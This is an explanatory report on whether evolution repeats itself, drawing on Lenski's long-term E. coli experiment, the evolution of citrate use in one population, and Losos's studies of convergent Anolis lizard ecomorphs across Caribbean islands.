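# Does evolution repeat itself? Lenski's E. coli, Losos's lizards and convergence among trained models

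## Whether evolution repeats itself, and what twelve E. coli populations showed

The repeatability of evolution is the degree to which populations that start alike, or that face the same conditions, end up with the same traits and genes. Biologists have argued about it for decades, partly because natural selection is systematic, tending to spread the variants that survive and reproduce better in a given environment, while the mutations that supply those variants arise by chance. The two main bodies of evidence are Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), which has followed twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* since 1988, and Jonathan Losos's comparisons of *Anolis* lizards across the islands of the Caribbean.

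Stephen Jay Gould, a Harvard palaeontologist, gave the debate its modern form. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He expected each replay to produce a different living world. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again." He also thought nobody could ever do the experiment.

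Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, took the opposite view. His position, as quoted by the LTEE biologist Zachary Blount in American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017), is that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." The evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar features. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, points out that flight evolved at least twice, and quite possibly four times, among the theropod dinosaurs. He anticipates the objection that theropods were already well prepared for flight, since they walked on two legs and had feathers or something like them. In response, he asks how likely theropods were to evolve in the first place, and points to *Effigia*, a Triassic reptile that was not a dinosaur but had a strikingly theropod-like body.

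This doesn't quite settle the question, since *Effigia* was a reptile too. A list of convergences also can't show how often evolution converges, because it leaves out the many cases where similar conditions produced different results. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) gives the example of the woodpecker and the aye-aye, a lemur. Both dig grubs out of dead wood, but they evolved different anatomy for it because the woodpecker's ancestors had beaks and the aye-aye's had fingers.

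### What Gould meant by contingency

Gould called evolution's sensitivity to its own past "contingency", but he never formally defined the term. Blount and colleagues, following the philosopher John Beatty, trace much of the later confusion to two versions of the thought experiment in *Wonderful Life*. In one, the tape restarts from identical conditions, and contingency means that the outcome can still differ. In the other, a small detail differs at the start, and contingency means that the outcome depends on what happened earlier.

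Either can occur without the other. Two identical populations might end up different because of one lucky mutation at the last moment, even if nothing earlier in their history mattered. An outcome might also depend entirely on the starting conditions and yet follow from them every time.

Under Beatty's definition, which covers both ideas, an outcome is contingent if it depends on a past that did not have to happen. Another philosopher, Eric Desjardins, describes this as path dependence. Several paths lead from one initial state to several possible outcomes, and each event along a path changes the odds of what comes later. On this account, a difference at the start and an accident halfway through are the same kind of thing. The rest of this report uses "historical contingency" in this sense.

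### How identical populations come to differ

Three processes shape evolution in a population without sex. Mutation creates new variants at random, and selection spreads the ones that reproduce better. The third process, genetic drift, is chance variation in which individuals leave descendants. It can let a harmful variant take over a small population, and even in a large one it can wipe out a useful variant that only a few individuals carry. Identical populations in identical flasks will therefore pick up different mutations in a different order.

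Whether this matters in the long run depends largely on epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Biologists often picture it with an adaptive landscape, where each genotype has a location and its fitness is the height of the ground there. Selection tends to move a population uphill. If each mutation has the same benefit regardless of the others, the landscape is smooth with a single peak, and the order of mutations affects only the route to it.

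Now suppose instead that a genotype with neither of two mutations has a fitness of 1.00, that either mutation alone lowers this to 0.95, and that both together raise it to 1.10. A population with neither is stuck on a low peak, because gaining either mutation first would lower its fitness. If drift leaves it with one of the two, the same selection can then take it to 1.10. A landscape with many such peaks is called rugged, and chance events early on can determine which peak a population reaches. This picture is crude because real genotypes vary in far too many dimensions to draw, but it shows why a strong role for selection doesn't by itself guarantee repetition.

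### Three ways to rerun the tape

Microbes let researchers run a small-scale version of Gould's otherwise impossible experiment. They breed quickly, a single cell can start any number of identical populations, and many species survive freezing, so a laboratory can keep living ancestors in storage.

The simplest design is the parallel replay, in which identical populations evolve separately under identical conditions to test whether they reach the same result. An analytic replay begins with a known outcome in one population and restarts that population from samples frozen at different times. If the outcome recurs only from later samples, a change between the earlier and later samples must have made it more likely. In a historical difference experiment, populations first acquire different histories, then move to a common environment, where the experimenter can see whether their differences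 persist. This is the most direct of the three tests of whether the past still matters when conditions change.

### One ancestor, twelve flasks

The LTEE is the best-studied parallel replay. Lenski (2023), in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, recalls that he planned to run it for only 2,000 generations. All twelve populations descend from one strain. Each lives in a flask with 10 ml of a simple medium, where the limiting food, glucose, is scarce enough that the flask holds about 500 million cells at the end of the day. The medium also contains citrate, which helps the cells take up iron but which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. When Lenski once left it out, the bacteria grew well on some days and not at all on others.

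Every day someone moves 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium. After this 100-fold dilution, the transferred cells must multiply 100-fold to use up the new glucose, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 generations. The transfer also causes drift, because a mutation in a single cell at the end of the day has only a 1% chance of reaching the next flask, however useful it might have been. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, researchers freeze a sample of each population.

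The experiment has moved several times. LTEE's *Return of the coli* (2025) describes the latest move, in which the bacteria returned to Michigan State University after 7,000 generations in Texas. The experiment resumed there at generation 82,000 on September 10, 2025. With uninterrupted transfers since then, the bacteria would reach roughly generation 85,000 by December 2026.

### What repeated and what did not

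To measure fitness, researchers mix an evolved population with a reference strain, let the two compete in the usual medium, and count both at the start and the end. A harmless genetic marker turns the colonies of one competitor red and leaves the other's white. Relative fitness is the ratio of their growth rates:

w = ln(fold growth of the evolved strain) / ln(fold growth of the reference strain)

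If the evolved cells multiply 120-fold while the reference multiplies 80-fold, w is 4.79 / 4.38, or about 1.09.

This number measures fitness in competition with the ancestor. When grown alone, the evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than the ancestor, though larger ones, as *The stagnation paradox* explains. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, used a model based on growth data from yeast mutants to show that fitness per generation, which the LTEE uses, can rank the same mutants differently from fitness per growth cycle. This is a bigger problem for comparisons between laboratories than for comparisons among the twelve populations, which share one protocol.

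By this measure, the populations look very much alike. All of them became much fitter than the ancestor, quickly at first and then more slowly. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), Lenski describes the first 2,000 generations as a series of steps, in which single mutations of large effect took over. Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted a curve to the average over 50,000 generations in 2013:

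w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Here t is the number of generations. The formula gives a fitness of about 1.26 at generation 2,000 and 1.72 at generation 60,000, so more than a third of the total gain came in the first 2,000 generations. The curve keeps flattening but has no ceiling, and it fitted better than a curve with one. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested both curves on later samples, with more than 1,100 new competitions. Fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The open-ended curve predicted 3.9%, and the curve with a ceiling predicted 1.3%.

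The same competitions were precise enough to show that the populations differed in fitness. Lenski and colleagues could use only nine of the twelve, because the others had either evolved to eat citrate or stopped forming colonies that could be counted reliably. At generation 60,000, the standard deviation in fitness among the nine was about 5% after removing measurement error. Part of this came from three populations with very high mutation rates, which had become fitter than the others. Without those three it was just under 4%, and without one further outlier it was 1.4%. These differences are small next to a fitness gain of some 70%, but they are real and had persisted for tens of thousands of generations.

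The outlier, a population labelled Ara+1, is probably the best evidence that the fitness landscape is rugged in places. Beneficial mutations in the LTEE tend to help less the fitter their carrier already is, a pattern called diminishing-returns epistasis, so the least fit population should have been catching up. Yet Ara+1, which was at least 4% less fit than every other population in the test, improved the least between generations 40,000 and 60,000. Lenski and colleagues conclude that it had got stuck in a part of the landscape with fewer ways to improve. They suspect the cause was a mobile piece of DNA that had been inserting itself around the genome, since insertions tend to wreck genes and leave less room for fine adjustment, but they call this conjecture. By contrast, when researchers combined the first five mutations to take over in another population, the landscape looked fairly smooth.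 Both findings may well be right for the parts of the landscape they cover.

The populations evolved less consistently in other respects than they did in fitness. All twelve evolved larger cells. In an *eLife* study, populations that shared few mutations had remarkably similar changes in gene expression. Beneficial mutations occurred in many of the same genes in some or all populations, but very few were identical in DNA sequence.

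Some genes that lost their function to an inserted piece of DNA in one population acquired single-letter changes in others, which suggests that the benefit came from weakening or disabling the gene. Many different mutations can do that, and if they all help growth about equally, there is no reason to expect selection to favor the same one in every population.

Other changes appeared in only some populations. Half of the twelve evolved much higher mutation rates through defects in DNA repair; in the three of these that Lenski and colleagues tested, the rate of point mutations had risen roughly 100-fold. Benjamin Good and colleagues found in 2017 that separate lineages had coexisted for long periods in 75% of the populations, even though Lenski had chosen a thin, simple medium partly to prevent this. Cells in a rich culture leak by-products that a second type can live on. When Blount and colleagues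 wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether these small ecosystems worked the same way in each flask, so it's hard to say how much of a repetition this is.

Populations with nearly the same fitness on glucose, the sugar they evolved on, vary considerably on other foods. One population also evolved the ability to eat citrate after about 31,000 generations, and none of the others has. Conway Morris grants that this was an accident but considers it "of only parochial relevance", since most other bacteria can already use citrate. He is counting how often the ability arises across all microbes, while the LTEE measures how often it arises from one ancestor. Much of the disagreement about repeatability comes from a similar difference in what is being counted.

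A recent reanalysis suggests that the pace of genetic change also follows a regular pattern. Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026), in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, modelled organisms in which each mutation affects only one of two functions. When several beneficial mutations compete at once, the function whose available mutations are more beneficial improves while the other stalls. As those gains shrink, the population reaches a state where both functions improve at the same rate. The theory predicts two phases of genome evolution, and Kim and colleagues found support for them in DNA data from the LTEE. If they are right, some of the repetition comes from how the organism is built as well as from the environment.

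### Twelve histories on a new sugar

In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues published the first experiment that explicitly measured the effect of history, using the LTEE. They took one clone from each of the twelve populations at generation 2,000 and founded three new populations from each clone, 36 in all. The new populations evolved for 1,000 generations in the same medium, but with maltose, another sugar, in place of glucose.

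The value of the design lies in its two layers of replication. Write the fitness of replicate *j* from founder *i* as

y_ij = m + h_i + c_ij

where m is the average over all the populations, h_i is the part that all three descendants of founder *i* share, and c_ij is the part peculiar to one replicate. Adaptation is the rise in m between the start and the end. History is the variance of h, since replicates from one founder have the same past. Chance is the variance of c, because those replicates began as genetic copies in the same medium and only luck could separate them.

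The mean of three replicates still includes some chance variation, so the variance among founder means equals the variance of h plus one third of the variance of c. An experimenter has to subtract that third, and allow for measurement error, before attributing the remainder to history.

The twelve clones differed greatly in their initial fitness on maltose. During their 2,000 generations on glucose, selection had not acted on growth on maltose, and their various mutations had different side effects on it. On maltose, the populations rapidly converged on similar fitness, as the descendants of clones that started out behind caught up. History and chance had stronger effects on cell size, which is only weakly linked to fitness. This would be expected if selection erases the effects of history, since it can only erase differences that affect reproduction.

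The fitness result is limited evidence, partly because two thousand generations is a short history. Sequencing by Olivier Tenaillon and colleagues later found an average of about 7.5 mutations per population over that period. Similar fitness also doesn't imply similar genes. In several later experiments of this type, the populations converged in fitness but kept genetic traces of their different pasts.

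### Fifty-one laboratory studies

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species, from viruses to multicellular organisms. Parallel replays were used in 35 studies, analytic replays in 5 and historical difference designs in 14, with some studies using more than one design. They chose the studies for variety and did no formal meta-analysis, so the survey illustrates the range of outcomes but does not measure how often each occurs.

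Most parallel replays resembled the LTEE. Replicates changed in broadly the same direction, but they differed more in physical traits than in fitness, and more still in their genes. In one exception, Sinéad Collins and Graham Bell grew five replicate populations of algae under raised carbon dioxide and saw two starkly different responses.

The few analytic replays all found that outcomes depended on small earlier differences. In one, Robert Woods and colleagues studied another LTEE population, in which one lineage had replaced another despite being less fit early on. They restarted evolution from early clones of both lineages, and the clones from the winning lineage tended to win again. An epistatic interaction between mutations at two sites had made these clones more likely to produce further highly beneficial mutations.

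The historical difference experiments gave more mixed results. Later adaptation largely erased the initial differences among 230 yeast strains from a cross between two very different parents. But two closely related genotypes of a virus differed distinctly in their capacity for further improvement, and *E. coli* from different animal hosts adapted to glucose medium at different rates, a difference that their initial fitness did not explain. Blount and colleagues conclude that selection is less able to produce convergence the longer populations have been apart and the more their past environments differed.

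N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, tested this over a much greater evolutionary distance. They evolved fission yeast for 10,000 generations in the same medium and on the same kind of plate as an earlier experiment on budding yeast. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. Ten fission yeast populations survived to the end, and 19 genes acquired mutations in at least two of them, which is more repetition than chance would produce. Most of these genes help the cell cope with a lack of oxygen. In budding yeast, the repeated mutations were in genes for making adenine, for mating and for regulating a growth-signalling pathway. The two species had therefore adapted through different genes, although replicates within each species had largely repeated each other.

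## Why only one population evolved to use citrate

The medium in all twelve LTEE flasks has always held about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't eat citrate when oxygen is present because the cells can't bring it inside. The population Ara−3 overcame this barrier after about 31,000 generations. None of the other eleven had done so by roughly 80,000 generations, when Minnich and Hovde (2025) reviewed the case in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*.

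*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) traces the citrate in the growth medium to a 1950 recipe for isolating mutants with penicillin, so it was not added as a test. Citrate made the penicillin more lethal. About 10 micromoles per litre is enough to help the cells take up iron, but the recipe used 1,700, and later laboratories kept the recipe.

### A cloudy flask

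Blount describes the trait's discovery in his doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011). In January 2003, during the daily transfer, Tim Cooper noticed that Ara−3 was much cloudier than the other cultures. Contamination had caused every earlier case of such cloudiness, so the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. This time the researchers tested the cells and found that they could live on citrate and carried mutations unique to Ara−3.

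The frozen samples show that the population nearly lost the trait. Cells able to use citrate, called Cit+, made up about 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500. Their share rose to nearly 20% by generation 32,500, then fell to about 1% by generation 33,000. According to Blount, the early Cit+ cells barely grew on citrate, and a lineage without the trait (Cit−) with some new advantage on glucose almost drove them out. The Cit+ cells took over only after further mutations improved their use of citrate.

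### Two explanations and three replays

By then, each population had gone through billions of mutations in a genome of about 4.6 million DNA letters, so every single-letter change had probably occurred many times in each population. If one such change had been enough to let the bacteria use citrate, all twelve populations should have evolved the ability early on.

Blount, Borland and Lenski considered two explanations in 2008. The trait might have needed one extremely rare mutation, such as a particular rearrangement of the chromosome, which was equally unlikely at any point in the experiment. Or it might have needed a more ordinary mutation that could occur, or have an effect, only in cells that already carried certain others. An analytic replay can distinguish between these explanations. Clones from every generation should produce Cit+ mutants at the same low rate if the first is correct,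 whereas later clones should produce them more often if the second is.

The team ran three such replays. One repeated the LTEE's conditions for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, the team spread huge numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the only food and left them for weeks.

| Replay | Cultures | Cit+ mutants | Source of the clones that produced them | Chance of a result this skewed if generation made no difference |
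|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTEE conditions | 72 | 4 | generations 30,500 to 32,500 | 0.0085 |
| Plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | generations 32,000 and 32,500 | 0.0007 |
| Plates, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | generations 20,000 to 32,000 | 0.08 |

In the three replays, 13 of the 270 clones produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. The largest replay gave the weakest evidence against a constant mutation rate, mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 produced two mutants. The combined results still rule out a constant rate (p < 0.0001).

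The mutation rates are less decisive. If a fraction P₀ of cultures, each with N cells, yields no mutants, the rate per cell is

μ = −ln(P₀) / N

In a separate test of clones already known to be able to produce mutants, 278 of 280 cultures yielded none. Each culture held about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ cells, which gives a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³. The ancestor yielded no mutants among 8.4 × 10¹² cells, so its rate is probably below 3.6 × 10⁻¹³. Another 9 × 10¹² cells, from clones of the first 15,000 generations, also yielded none. By these figures the rate at least doubled, but the uncertainty range for the later rate includes the ancestor's upper limit, so the pattern across generations is better evidence than the size of the increase.

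Each explanation was partly right. Even in the later clones, the rate of mutation to Cit+ was hundreds of times lower than the rate of a typical single-letter mutation. In the largest replay, seven of the eight successful plates had several Cit+ colonies, which suggests that a mutation arose while the culture was still growing and passed to many descendants. But no colony appeared for at least eight days, although established Cit+ mutants form colonies in about two. Blount infers that the cells needed another mutation after they reached the plate, so the low rate may reflect the need for both mutations.

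### How the trait arose

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced 29 clones from Ara−3. They divided the evolution of citrate use into three stages: potentiation made the trait possible, actualization produced it in a weak form, and refinement made it useful.

Actualization is the easiest of these to identify. *E. coli* has a gene called *citT* for a protein that brings citrate into the cell and sends out succinate, a smaller molecule, in exchange. The gene is normally off when oxygen is present. In the Cit+ lineage, a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters containing *citT* was duplicated end to end. This put the second copy of *citT* next to the promoter, or "on" switch, of a neighbouring gene called *rnk*, which is active in oxygen. The cell could then make the citrate transporter in oxygen too.

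When the team inserted this arrangement into a Cit− clone from generation 32,000, the clone became Cit+, but only weakly. It took more than 60 hours after running out of glucose to start growing on citrate, while the LTEE transfers cells to fresh medium every 24 hours. Even so, the clone had a 1% advantage over its parent in competition. Thirteen descendants of a Cit+ clone had reverted to Cit−, and all of them had lost the duplication.

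Refinement began with extra copies of the new arrangement, up to nine in later Cit+ genomes. When the researchers put many copies into a Cit− clone on a plasmid, a small separate ring of DNA, it grew well on citrate. In 2012 they thought this could explain the population's expansion. Later work gave a larger role to a mutation that switched on *dctA*, the gene for a transporter that brings succinate back into the cell. Without this transporter, a cell loses four carbon atoms in succinate for every six it imports in citrate. Recovering the succinate lets the cell trade it again for more citrate.

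After citrate use evolved, the population grew several-fold, and Cit− cells survived as a minority because they grew faster on glucose. In test mixtures, the Cit− cells settled at about 1% whatever their starting share. By generation 36,000, the Cit+ lineage had also evolved a high mutation rate. Leon and colleagues describe the resulting community as unique to this flask.

Potentiation is harder to study, because a potentiated cell looks like any other until one of its descendants becomes Cit+. Blount and colleagues therefore worked out where each replay clone sat in the family tree. By generation 20,000, Ara−3 had split into three long-lived branches, or clades, and the Cit+ cells later arose in clade 3. In the replays, 8 of the 37 clones from clade 3 produced Cit+ mutants (22%), against 4 of the 152 from clades 1 and 2 (2.6%). If the clade made no difference, clade 3 should have had two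 or three of the twelve successful clones, and a split this uneven would have a probability of 0.0003.

The team concluded that potentiation took at least two mutations. One probably arose before the clades separated, since all three clades produced some citrate-using mutants and the ancestor produced none. Another arose in clade 3. Even a potentiated clone usually fails to produce a mutant in a given trial, so neither percentage is the true share of potentiated clones.

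The earlier mutations might have made the *citT* duplication more likely to occur, or made it work better once it had occurred, which would be epistasis. The evidence mostly favors epistasis. When the team gave the many-copy plasmid to the ancestor and to one clone from each clade, all of them could use citrate, but only the clade 3 clone grew on it quickly and reliably. The 19 Cit+ mutants that evolved in the replays and rate tests all had mutations affecting *citT*, but the mutations varied. Eight had duplications, no two with the same boundaries, and six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted near *citT*. If the earlier mutations had made one specific rearrangement more likely, it should have recurred. However, Blount and colleagues couldn't rule out that the region had also become more prone to rearrangement in general.

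### Acetate and the *gltA* mutation

One potentiating mutation, *gltA1*, spread for reasons unrelated to the citrate in the medium. *E. coli* growing on glucose releases acetate, then eats it once the glucose is gone. To do so, it uses citrate synthase, an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell and is encoded by the gene *gltA*. In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015), Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues studied the *gltA1* mutation, which stops the cell from inhibiting this enzyme when energy is plentiful.

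Researchers took two Cit− clones from generation 25,000 that carried the *gltA1* mutation and compared each with a version in which they had reversed it. In medium with extra acetate, the mutation helped both clones. In the ordinary LTEE medium, it gave one clone an advantage of about 3.5% and made no detectable difference to the other.

The team then undid the *gltA1* mutation in the earliest known Cit+ clone. The *citT* duplication was neutral or slightly helpful with *gltA1* in place, but without it caused a long delay before growth and a severe loss of fitness. A new Cit+ lineage that lacked *gltA1* in this genetic background would almost certainly have died out before it could improve. Earlier adaptation to acetate had therefore made the cell able to tolerate a mutation for using citrate.

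The same mutation became harmful once the cells could use citrate well. New *gltA* mutations then reduced the enzyme's activity below the ancestor's level, and one of them had taken over the population by generation 38,000.

### Helpful, harmful, then helpful again

If potentiation built up steadily, activating *citT* should have become more and more beneficial over time. Leon and colleagues tested this by inserting one active copy of the gene into the ancestor and into clones from many points in the history of Ara−3, then measuring its effect on fitness.

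In the ancestor and two early clones, the active copy raised fitness by about 1.7%, though the uncertainty range includes zero. In typical clones from generations 10,000 to 20,000, it lowered fitness by 5.4%. Between generations 25,000 and 27,000 it made little difference, and from 29,000 it raised fitness by 2.4%. In clones from some side branches, it lowered fitness by more than 20%. One of these clones already carried *gltA1*, so that mutation alone was not enough to make the active copy beneficial.

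Why, then, didn't the ancestor's descendants evolve the trait at once? Leon and colleagues' answer is competition. Beneficial mutations accumulate in the LTEE roughly as

n = 0.135√t

where n is the number of beneficial mutations after t generations. Combined with the average fitness curve from the previous section, this implies that the third beneficial mutation, at about generation 500, was worth around 5%. The tenth, near generation 5,500, was worth around 2.6%, and the twenty-third, near generation 29,000, around 1.3%. A weak Cit+ cell with an advantage of 1% or 2% would have lost to its rivals early on. By generation 29,000, the same trait was among the best improvements available.

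This part of the argument is the least secure, because the benefit in the ancestor is close to the smallest effect that such competitions can detect. The evidence for the harmful period in the middle is much stronger. That period also changes the meaning of potentiation, because on this account a Cit+ mutation could appear at almost any time, and the population's history determined whether its carriers would last long enough to acquire the *dctA* mutation.

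### The dispute over direct selection

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich challenged the whole interpretation in *Rapid evolution of citrate utilization by Escherichia coli by direct selection* (2016). They started from a 1982 result in which Barry Hall isolated Cit+ mutants of K-12, another laboratory strain of *E. coli*, in 14 days. The LTEE, which uses a strain called B, had taken 15 years. With citrate as the only food, Van Hofwegen and colleagues obtained many independent mutants within 12 to 100 generations, through the same kind of *citT* amplification and promoter capture as in Ara−3. They concluded that the LTEE's mutant was "not a unique evolutionary event" and was rare because of the experimental conditions (quoted on the biology blog Sandwalk, 2016).

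Minnich and Hovde add that when they followed the LTEE protocol but transferred the cells weekly instead of daily, Cit+ variants appeared after one or two transfers. Extra copies of a gene arise often and are easily lost. On this view, the daily cycle selects for extra copies of *citT* after the glucose runs out and against them when fresh glucose arrives, while a longer time between transfers lets cells with extra copies multiply and acquire a new promoter. John Roth and Sophie Maisnier-Patin made a similar argument in a 2016 commentary, attributing the delay to intermittent selection instead of historical contingency.

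Blount and Lenski disputed the criticism of contingency and the significance of the speed in a reply on Lenski's blog. A post on the blog Sandwalk supported them. Leon and colleagues later made the case in more detail, arguing that when cells are starving with citrate available, any ability to use it is a huge advantage, even if it slows growth on glucose, and no rival can win by growing faster on glucose. Such an experiment removes the obstacles that made history matter in the LTEE.

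This reply is good but incomplete. Two of the three replays in 2008 also used plates with citrate as the only food, and later clones still did better on them, clearly in one of the two. So history must still have some effect under starvation.

Minnich and Hovde also argue that the result depended on the choice of strain. In K-12, succinate outside the cell switches *dctA* on. Strain B has a small deletion in the gene *dcuS* that breaks this switch, so B needs an extra mutation that K-12 does not. Minnich and Hovde estimate the combined probability of activating *citT* and repairing the succinate supply at about 10⁻¹⁴ per cell, and compare this with roughly 10¹⁴ cells over 33,000 generations. They think all twelve flasks would probably have become Cit+ quickly with K-12.

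Minnich and Hovde's cell count looks too high. A flask that reaches 500 million cells a day produces about 2.5 × 10¹² over that period, so twelve flasks produce about 3 × 10¹³. At their estimated rate, the expected number of successes in the whole experiment is 0.3, so a single success would still not be very surprising. The calculation can explain a long wait but not the results of the replays. Both early and late clones had inherited the broken *dcuS*, yet the late ones produced more mutants, at a measured rate about 66 times Minnich and Hovde's estimate.

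The *dcuS* deletion also supports the case for contingency in the broad sense. If a five-letter deletion in strain B's past is why only one population evolved to use citrate, and slowly, when all twelve would otherwise have done so quickly, then the outcome depended on history from before the experiment began in 1988 as well as after.

Ashley Taylor, who covered the argument for *The Scientist* in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, called it more about semantics than science. That seems right about whether a rewired transporter counts as a real novelty, since both sides describe the same rewiring. On contingency, the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Direct selection shows that *E. coli* can evolve to use citrate quickly and repeatedly, usually through the same two transporters. The replays show that under daily transfers with glucose, the chance of evolving the trait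 depended on what had already happened in Ara−3. Quandt and colleagues' strains fit both findings. The LTEE ancestor grew well on citrate once they gave it an active *citT* and the *dctA* mutation. It needed only a few genetic changes, but they were unlikely to accumulate with glucose arriving every day.

The other eleven populations may still evolve to use citrate. When Leon and colleagues wrote in 2018, none was known to have deleted *citT* or *dctA*, and competition from other beneficial mutations had weakened in all of them. But all twelve populations have mutations in the gene *nadR*, and in Ara−3 this mutation arose around the time that activating *citT* became harmful. If the mutation caused that change, the others may be in the state Ara−3 had reached by generation 10,000, and would need further changes to their metabolism before using citrate could benefit them.

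## Anolis lizards: island comparisons, field experiments and Losos's book

The twelve LTEE populations began as copies of one strain in identical flasks. The anoles of the Greater Antilles come fairly close to this setup, though no wild animals match it. Anoles are small lizards of the genus *Anolis*, and most live in trees and bushes. Their ancestors reached these Caribbean islands more than 40 million years ago. Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico have much the same climate and very similar plants, and anoles diversified largely independently on each.

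### The same types on four islands

Ernest Williams, a curator at Harvard's Museum of Comparative Zoology, pointed out in the 1970s that the same kinds of anole turn up on island after island. He called these kinds ecomorphs and named each after the part of the habitat it uses. A trunk-ground anole perches head-down near the base of a tree, and its long hindlegs help it jump down and run after insects. A twig anole is slender and short-legged and creeps along the thinnest branches.

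The difference in leg length reflects a trade-off. Longer legs make a lizard faster on broad surfaces, but shorter legs make it more sure-footed on narrow ones. Toe pads, whose scales have microscopic hairs that cling to smooth surfaces, also vary with habitat. They are large in trunk-crown anoles, which live up among the leaves, and small in trunk-ground anoles.

Losos, Glor and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptation, Speciation, and Convergence*, counted the species of each type:

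| Island | Trunk-ground | Grass-bush | Trunk-crown | Twig | Crown-giant | Trunk | Found on one island only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 14 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Hispaniola | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Jamaica | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Puerto Rico | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only three of the 24 combinations of ecomorph and island are empty, and the six ecomorphs include 95 of the 116 species. These figures slightly overstate the evidence for repetition, because Williams picked out the ecomorphs for their recurrence and because the 14 trunk-ground species on Cuba mostly reflect one origin followed by repeated speciation.

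The pattern could also have arisen if each ecomorph evolved once and then spread to the other islands. Losos, Jackman and colleagues (1998), in *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards*, tested this with a family tree built from more than 1,400 letters of mitochondrial DNA. If twig anoles had evolved once, those on different islands should be each other's closest relatives. With two possible exceptions, members of the same ecomorph on different islands were not closely related.

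The team then counted the smallest number of switches between ecomorphs that could have produced the living species. If each of the six types had arisen only once, about five switches would have been enough, but the best tree needed 17. Trees with 15 or 16 switches fitted the DNA about as well, but the team could statistically reject every tree with fewer than 15.

In an interview with Sridhar (2020), *Revisiting Losos et al. 1998*, Losos defended the main result, saying that larger DNA datasets had changed only minor details of the tree. But he now considers it hopeless to work out the order in which the ecomorphs evolved, as he and others had tried to do, because traits that change this quickly leave too little trace of what the ancestors looked like. The number of switches between ecomorphs is therefore less certain than the conclusion that they evolved separately.

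Within a single island, most ecomorphs have evolved only once. Losos and his co-authors attribute this to competition, since a lineage that already lives on twigs makes it hard for another to move in. Consistent with this, introduced anoles have spread only where no similar species was already present. History therefore strongly affects which lineage becomes which type, though it has little effect on which types an island ends up with.

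### Are the matches closer than chance?

A family tree can show that two twig anoles evolved separately, but not whether the islands' anoles as a whole match unusually well. Mahler, Ingram and colleagues point out in *Testing for exceptional among-island convergence in Greater Antillean Anolis* that any large group of species will produce some look-alikes by accident. Picking out the most similar pairs afterwards would make almost any group look convergent.

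The full study, *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (Mahler, Ingram and colleagues, 2013), avoided this by including nearly every species. Luke Mahler measured 100 of the 119 species then known from the Greater Antilles, recording body, tail and leg length, the number of toe-pad scales and other traits that affect survival (Yong, *Lookalike Lizards and the Predictability of Evolution*, 2013).

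The first test used these measurements to find each species' nearest neighbour, the most similar species on any other island. The team averaged the distances between neighbours and compared the result with many simulations of anole evolution without convergence. Losos explains in his Anole Annals post, *Replaying The Tape Of Life*, that the real average was far below the simulated ones. A typical anole therefore has a closer match on another island than would be expected without convergence.

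The second test estimated the adaptive landscape itself. It treats the evolution of a trait X as a random walk with a pull towards a peak:

dX = α(θ − X)dt + σ dB

Here θ is the position of the peak, α is the strength of the pull, and σ sets the size of the random steps dB. The method adds new peaks to branches of the family tree as long as the fit improves enough to justify the added complexity. It then tests whether peaks from separate parts of the tree can be merged. If a Cuban and a Jamaican lineage can share a peak without making the fit worse, they count as convergent.

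The method assigned close to half of the peaks for the 100 species to more than one part of the tree, according to Anole Annals' *World Congress Of Herpetology 7* (2012). Simulated data rarely produced so much convergence. Many, but not all, of the shared peaks corresponded to Williams's ecomorphs. This is good independent support for his classification, because the method uses measurements and the family tree without relying on his groupings.

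Patton, Harmon and colleagues (2021) applied a stricter test in *When adaptive radiations collide*, counting only the most extreme 1% of convergent pairs among all anoles. The Greater Antilles had 1.14 times as many such pairs as a neutral model predicted, which is no real excess. Patton and colleagues suggest that members of an ecomorph are alike but often still quite distinctive. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a whole fauna can match better than chance without containing many near-duplicates.

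### Watching selection on small islands

These comparisons use the results of evolution to infer a process that took tens of millions of years. Losos has also run experiments in the Bahamas, where the brown anole, *Anolis sagrei*, lives on many small islands. *Adaptive differentiation following experimental island colonization in Anolis lizards* (1997) reports an experiment in which researchers moved brown anoles from one source to a set of small islands and measured their descendants 10 to 14 years later. The populations had diverged from each other, and they had changed most where the vegetation differed most from that of the source. The direction of change matched the pattern among anole species across the Caribbean.

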